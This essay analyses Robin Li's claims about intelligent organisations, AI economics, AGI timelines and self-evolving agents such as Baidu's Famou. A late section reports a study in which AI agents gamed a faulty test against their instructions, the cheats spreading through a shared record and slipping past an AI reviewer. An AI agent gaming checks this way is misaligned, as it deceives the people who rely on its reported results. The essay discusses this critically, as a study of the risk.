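The comparison is historically sound. The economic historian Paul David applied it to computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Many owners first replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. The bigger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in cheaper single-storey buildings. In 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American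 factories. Their share reached about half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity grew much faster in the decade that followed.

At the APEC summit, Li simplified this into a story about the assembly line, saying that electricity had added little to GDP until the assembly line was invented. DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事* (2026) also dates the change to Ford's 1913 line. The assembly line was important, but factories without one also gained from individual motors.

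David's history supports Li's argument less well on timing. Many owners waited because their old factories still worked, which was often reasonable. They were also planning around a motor that would do much the same job ten years later. By contrast, Li said that new models had come out almost daily in 2026, and he had warned developers that a better model can make their work obsolete. A company that redesigns itself around this year's agents runs the same risk of seeing that work become obsolete.

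Recent survey data support Li's claim that there is a gap between individual and company gains. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, 80% said AI had made them more efficient, while 37% said it had added to their company's operating profit. These figures appear in *AI业务收入占比又过半，百度押注智能组织的深层逻辑* (2026), a pro-Baidu paid feature on Caixin's website. The figures don't show that old ways of organising work cause the gap. About a fifth of the respondents said running costs had made their company limit its use of AI, which is a simpler explanation for some of the gap.

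### Three principles and two kinds of job

The first of Li's three principles for an intelligent organisation is to break down the boundaries between jobs. In his view, the job was the basic unit of the industrial age and the task will be the basic unit of the next age, with people and agents forming a network around tasks.

Baidu's example comes from its digital-human business. According to the paid article, a new graduate there delivered in one day a feature that would previously have taken people in five roles at least ten days. Across the whole unit, delivery times fell by 28.8% in the third quarter, which is still a good result but much smaller than the 90% reduction in the example.

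The second principle is to record the unwritten knowledge of experienced employees so that agents and colleagues can use it. Baidu says it has stored more than 20,000 such "skills". Li called this a moat that competitors can't copy, buy or poach. That is doubtful, because while writing methods down makes a company less dependent on the people who know them, it also makes the methods easier to copy.

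A study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues offers independent evidence that sharing this sort of knowledge helps. It covered 5,172 customer-service workers whose employer gave them an AI assistant. Workers resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less experienced workers gained about 30%. The researchers attributed the gains to the assistant passing on the best workers' methods. The paid feature cites this in support of Li, but the workers kept their old jobs and the company hadn't reorganised around AI. In Li's comparison, the company had put a new motor in an old factory, yet the assistant helped straight away.

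The third principle is to design each process as a loop, so that measured results improve the next attempt. In Baidu's internal audits, for example, AI helps plan the work and look for risks. Human experts then review its findings and add what they know to the rules. Baidu says 40% of its audit work now runs automatically.

Li expects jobs to converge on two types as a result: "builders", who create new things, and "sellers", who deal with other people and win their trust. Baidu's auditors are hard to place in either group, since their remaining work is checking what the AI has done. Lenovo uses AI to forecast demand, but Yang said on stage that AI produces a first draft and people still make the final judgement. Checking and deciding may become a larger part of many jobs as agents do more, and Li's two categories barely cover either.

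### Who earns the money, and the bubble

Some of the best evidence against Li comes from companies that kept building models. Anthropic was earning about $14 billion a year at the start of 2026, according to Cheng. Baidu's AI applications brought in 2.6 billion yuan in the third quarter, a rate of roughly $1.4 billion a year, or about a tenth as much.

Li could reply that many of Anthropic's customers are paying for applications. Cheng mentions users who pay $200 a month for Claude, and they presumably want finished work. By Li's definition, that makes Claude an application. But then the smartphone comparison fails, because the company that built the model also collects the money from the application. His 2023 advice assumed that the companies building models and the companies making money from applications would mostly be different.

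More applications would also increase demand for everything else Baidu sells. Li said in the November keynote that running models for users, rather than training them, would be the main long-term source of demand for AI chips, and he presented Baidu's next chips in the same speech, according to Beijing Business Today's *百度要建AI新工厂* (2026). He may still be right about applications, but he would have reason to promote them even if other companies' applications never made much profit.

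He has also warned three years in a row that the industry's spending might not pay off. At a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024, he said that a bubble was inevitable, as in the dot-com boom, and that perhaps 1% of companies would emerge from it and create great value. In November 2025, he warned that chips were taking too much of the money. At the APEC summit a year later, he said that AI had spread through applications more slowly than expected, and that most companies had seen no meaningful rise in revenue or profit. If this continued, the bubble "could become a reality", as translated in Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). He had called a bubble inevitable in 2024, but he now said companies could avoid one by finding better uses for AI and reorganising around it.

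Li called this the most urgent problem of 2026. Only five days earlier, he and Yang had agreed on stage that it was too early to discuss the return on AI spending and that companies should experiment boldly. A single company can reasonably experiment before it sees a profit, but when most companies do so at once and keep buying computing power, the result is the kind of spending he was warning about.

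Baidu earns money from that spending. According to 凤凰网's *李彦宏APEC峰会警示AI泡沫* (2026), the company reported its sixth consecutive fall in quarterly revenue the day before the summit, but a growing share of its profit comes from renting out graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing. Its three largest customers for that service all signed multi-year contracts when they renewed in 2026, one of them for six times as long as before.

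## What does Li say about AGI, self-improving AI and the risks?

In his best-known forecast about AGI, Li said it was more than ten years away. He was speaking on 22 May 2024 at the VivaTech conference in Paris, on stage with Maurice Lévy of the French advertising group Publicis.

### The forecast from Paris

NBC Bay Area quoted Li's reasons. He said that AGI means a computer "can be as smart as a human", that the most powerful models at the time were far from that, and that no one knew how to get there.

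Li was answering people who expected AGI within two to five years. Elon Musk had said earlier in 2024 that it would probably be available by 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in January that it could come in the "reasonably close-ish future", which is too vague to check.

Li's first reason is better than his second. If models are far from human level, AGI will probably take a while. But if nobody knows how to reach AGI, nobody knows how long it will take, so the second reason undermines Li's minimum of ten years as much as Musk's two.

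At the Harvard Business Review conference that October, Li reportedly gave a range of 10 to 30 years. Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*, which drew on a report in The Register, applies the range to both smarter-than-human AI and the loss of human jobs. It doesn't quote Li's sentence, so he may have been talking only about jobs.

Li's keynotes hardly mention AGI. Zhou (2024), in *Baidu told a sexy story*, notes that at Baidu World 2024 Li talked about agents, accurate images and particular applications while other AI companies were describing their visions of AGI. Coverage of Create 2026 by TechNode and Huanqiu, and of Baidu World 2026 by Xinhua, includes no remark from him about AGI. These are summaries, so he may have used the term in passing, but reporters would probably not have left out a new forecast. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can be confused with 通用智能体, which means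 a general-purpose agent and which Huanqiu uses for Baidu's DuMate.

### Has he changed the date?

Li gave his fullest later answer to TIME at Baidu World in November 2025, and the magazine published it two months later. He said he didn't think about AGI a lot and was "not even convinced" that there was such a thing as one model "better than anyone at every aspect" (Campbell, 2026, *Baidu’s Robin Li on China’s Push to Diffuse AI Throughout Society*).

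In the TIME interview, Li used AGI to mean AI that beats everyone at everything, a much higher standard than in Paris, where he meant AI as smart as a human. He therefore wasn't revising his earlier date. Someone could reasonably expect human-level AI in 2035 and still doubt that AI will ever beat everyone at everything.

Li argued that even someone as clever as Einstein can't easily solve a problem they don't know exists. China's factories are full of such problems, he said, and Americans don't know that they need solving. This is a good reason to put AI developers in factories but a weaker argument against AGI, since a clever newcomer can learn what a factory's problems are, and an AI as smart as a human presumably could too. The view also suits Baidu, whose own model no longer leads. Li said the company trains Ernie to be good at what its search engine and digital humans need.

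Campbell asked about American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Li agreed that mainstream opinion in the United States saw it that way, and said China cared more about applications. In the edited interview he says that "the state invests hugely" in AGI, but the magazine's transcript of a video clip has "they invest hugely". The second version describes the United States better, since companies do most of the spending there.

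Li declined to guess how AI would change society in ten years, saying that a year earlier he couldn't have imagined AI as powerful as it had become. That is a sensible answer, but it fits poorly with his confidence in Paris that AGI would take more than ten years. The reports of his 2026 keynotes contain no new date, so the Paris forecast is still his latest clear one.

### The forecast against the evidence of late 2026

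Li's minimum timeline for AGI runs until May 2034, and nothing has disproved it yet. His statement that the best models were far from human intelligence has held up less well. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a 2002 conjecture about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof's construction was completely new.

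The models do less well on ordinary professional work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and described the results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model did any of the tasks to the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

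Li's definition leaves open what an AI must be as smart as a human at, so it's unclear which of these results matters more. By the end of 2026, AI had arguably matched humans at proving hard theorems, though it couldn't do the whole job of a competent employee. If the definition requires the whole job, Musk's forecast looks wrong. But 82% is hardly "far from" that standard, and Li's forecast is right only if the remaining gap lasts more than seven more years. It looks much less safe than it did in 2024.

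Part of the difference between the two results may come from how the work was checked. A computer can verify a formal proof line by line, so an AI can keep trying until the proof passes, whereas Epoch had to grade the models' work by hand. Li's account of how AI will improve depends on this kind of automatic checking.

### Self-evolution

At Create 2026, Li called self-evolution (自我进化) a defining theme of the AI era and applied it to agents, individuals and companies. The term refers to AI improving itself only when he applies it to agents. For individuals and companies, it mostly means learning to work with agents. One person might direct many agents, and a company would put people and agents in the same teams.

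According to TechNode, an agent of this kind learns from its surroundings, verifies its own results, corrects its errors and optimises how it works. Li said that once it can do this in a closed loop, it will depend on people much less. A simple example is a coding agent that can run the program it has written, read the error message, change the code and run it again. Previously, a programmer had to copy each error message back into the chatbot.

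Some of Baidu's products already help to build themselves. Miaoda reportedly writes about 90% of its own code. Xinhua gives the same share for DuMate, whose team released more than 160 updates in half a year. But these percentages don't show who chose the features or approved the changes.

### How Famou works

Baidu's most developed example is Famou (伐谋), an agent that improves a solution by repeatedly varying it and keeping the best versions. *The FM Agent* (Annan Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a technical paper from Baidu's cloud division, appears to describe the underlying system. Famou suits problems where answers are easy to score but good ones are hard to find, such as scheduling a factory or loading a ship.

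Famou begins with a "cold start", in which several agents write different programs for the same task. The system groups similar programs and distributes the groups among separate populations, called islands. On each island, it repeatedly picks some programs, alters one (mutation) or combines parts of two (crossover), then runs and scores the result. Programs with high scores are more likely to become parents of the next ones, and the system keeps the best programs in a separate pool.

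The islands keep the search from settling on one approach too early. If every program descended from one fairly good idea, the system could only refine that idea. Separate islands give a different approach time to improve before it competes with others, and occasional exchanges carry ideas between islands. The system also measures how varied each population is and adjusts how strongly it favours high-scoring programs.

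The score comes from an evaluator that the developers build for the problem. It can combine a numerical result, such as speed, with a language model's assessment. An expert can also watch the scores change and intervene by typing an instruction in ordinary language or editing the code. Annan Li and colleagues call the module for this "optional but recommended", so Baidu's engineers don't present Famou as something that should usually run alone.

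The port of Qingdao used Famou to work out where to put containers on a ship. The fullest account is in Roadshowing's *万物一体 Agents at Scale百度AI开发者大会*, machine-made minutes that at one point give Famou's name as "Punish-Cat". The team first rebuilt the data on each container's position and set out the real constraints. Famou then went through 248 rounds of improvement. The resulting plans reduced the number of "toppled" containers, which presumably means containers that cranes had to move to reach others. The port tried the system in live operation over the May Day holiday, less than two weeks before the conference, and its staff were pleased with it.

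The gain was 10.21%, but neither Roadshowing nor Huanqiu defines what rose. Roadshowing calls it efficiency, and Huanqiu calls it an absolute gain in an indicator. The minutes also mention a projection of nearly a million extra twenty-foot equivalent units a year. For that to match a 10.21% relative gain in traffic, the terminal would already have to handle nearly ten million a year, and enough extra ships would have to come to use the new capacity.

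### What improves, and what stays the same

Famou produced a better way of loading ships at Qingdao, but that doesn't mean it became any better at solving the next problem.

An agent can also improve its own methods, which is the purpose of Baidu's stored "skills". Baidu vice-president Chen Yang said that the organisation should evolve every time it does something, according to Ziniu News. *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) describes a system that automatically evolves the programs an agent uses to store and retrieve what it knows about a user. This could improve the agent's answers in every later conversation, even if the underlying model stays the same.

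Improving the underlying model is different again, because it means changing the numbers the model learned in training. People who worry about self-improving AI usually mean this kind, where a better model could design a still better one, and so on, with each step faster than the last. The reports of Li's keynotes don't attribute anything like this to Ernie.

The boundary is not completely firm, because a system like Famou could help Baidu to build a better Ernie, which could then power a better Famou. Annan Li and colleagues tested their system on the small programs that run AI calculations on graphics processors, and it made some of them 2 to 20 times faster than a standard tool did. Faster calculations make training cheaper. The system also won medals in 43.56% of the machine-learning competitions in their tests. People would still have to choose the goals, pay for the training and decide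 whether to release the result.

### "Measurable + looping = continuous evolution"

At Baidu World 2026, Li summarised the idea in a formula: measurable + looping = continuous evolution. He said that, given an objective measure, AI can improve a process in repeated loops, and a company becomes a highly automated organisation made of countless such loops.

The formula works only as well as the measure it uses. Suppose a port scores loading plans only by how often cranes have to move a container out of the way. A program could improve its score by making lorries wait until their containers were on top. With more rounds, the score would keep improving while the port got worse. This danger was smaller at Qingdao because the team used several indicators and port staff saw the results in real operations.

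AI agents do exploit such gaps. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents received programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault. An agent could pass only by writing code aimed at the test itself, which its instructions forbade.

When agents using one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, and 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The cause was one sentence in the team's instructions, stating that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated.

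Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Adding an AI reviewer didn't solve the problem. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

This matters for Baidu's stored skills. If an agent finds a trick that passes a faulty check and the company saves it as a successful method, other agents can reuse it. Vaid's results on passing methods along are mixed. When single agents were shown a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, cheating rose from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. But when a new agent received only a new problem and the notes of an agent that had seen the cheat, it was barely more likely to cheat than one whose predecessor had seen no cheat.

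The experiments don't show how often Baidu's agents cheat, because Vaid didn't test Ernie, all the tasks were programming problems with a deliberately faulty test, and most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Cheating isn't inevitable either. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the fault in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A company that follows Li's formula therefore needs agents and employees who can report that the measure is wrong, and somebody with the authority to change it.

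### The fear that AI is too slow

In Paris, Li said his fear about AI was that it was improving too slowly. He argued that a country's GDP is its population multiplied by each person's productivity. KrASIA's *Baidu CEO Robin Li urges faster AI development at Paris tech event* (2024) quotes him as saying that with generative AI or AGI, France could have "the productivity of eight billion people".

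The argument against delay is a serious one. If AI can do human work, each year of delay means losing what it would have produced that year, and ageing countries with fewer workers would lose the most. Delaying driverless cars may also lead to more deaths. But the largest benefit depends on AI as good as humans, which Li said was more than ten years away, and the argument doesn't cover whether moving faster makes serious accidents more likely.

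KrASIA contrasted Li with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and with the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Schmidt had warned that AI would develop very fast and that the negatives were "quite profound". Musk, who signed the letter, expected AGI by 2026, while Li expected it much later and wanted faster development. Each man's position fits his forecast, because someone who thinks powerful AI is far off expects more time to prepare for it. Li's relaxed view of the risks therefore rests partly on his forecast, and he would need another reason for it if AGI could arrive in five years.

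According to Zhou, Li said at Baidu World 2024, six months after Paris, that slower progress in foundation models was good for application developers and that a major version every two years was about right.

### Safeguards and regulation

Li has supported regulation in general terms. At a World Internet Conference event on 26 June 2023, he called for technological progress and safety controls to go together, with laws, regulations and ethical rules, according to Baidu Tech Salon's *Large Models Reshaping the Digital World*. The day before his Paris talk, he said at the Élysée Palace that companies such as Baidu must develop AI in a socially responsible way (Yicai).

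He was more specific with TIME, telling Campbell that there should be guardrails but that regulators should stay "a half step back", watch how the technology develops and then write the right rules. He said they can't be expected to understand models better than the people who build them, and that rules made too early would be a "speed bump for innovation".

Li's approach is reasonable for harms that appear gradually and that people can repair. If chatbots give bad advice about mortgages, a regulator can see the complaints and act. The approach works badly for a harm that is very large the first time it happens. China doesn't follow it with driverless cars, as Li acknowledged in the same interview. In China, the cars can't run unless a rule permits it, while in some American states they can run unless a rule forbids it.

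### Jobs

Li now expects AI to affect jobs sooner than he did in 2024. In October of that year he reportedly said that AI would displace human jobs in 10 to 30 years, though he also said that governments, companies and ordinary people should prepare. In November 2025 he told Campbell that AI would put downward pressure on employment in the near term. He expected it to create more jobs in the long run and gave the example of data labelling, saying that centres Baidu had helped cities set up employed thousands of people. That is a small number for China, and AI may take over the labelling too.

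At Baidu World 2026, Li said that jobs would not disappear. Baidu's own examples make this harder to believe. A sympathetic commentary in 钛媒体 describes two people using AI who did in one month what had taken ten people three months, but doesn't mention what happened to the other eight. The work took two person-months instead of thirty, so Baidu needs fewer people for it unless it finds fifteen times as much of that work to do.

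### The risks that the keynotes leave out

The keynotes deal mainly with risks that might put customers off buying AI. In 2024, Li said that large models had essentially stopped making things up, and he launched iRAG to reduce the same problem in images. His claim about large models was too optimistic. A year later, Ernie 5.0 still failed about a quarter of the questions on SimpleQA, although that test is deliberately hard and Li was talking about systems that can look things up. In 2026, he warned that companies buying tokens couldn't be sure which model they were getting, and offered Baidu's marketplace as the remedy. He has also warned about wasted spending and about companies that fail to reorganise.

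Reports of the two 2026 keynotes mention no warning from Li about criminals using AI, agents that cheat or exceed their instructions, or people losing control of very capable systems. DuMate has "comprehensive security mechanisms", according to the Create 2026 minutes, which don't explain them. Li thinks people still matter most in an intelligent organisation and that AI can't take over the chief executive's responsibility, according to 钛媒体. He also wants agents to check their own work with much less human involvement, which would make the chief executive responsible for more decisions that no person had reviewed.
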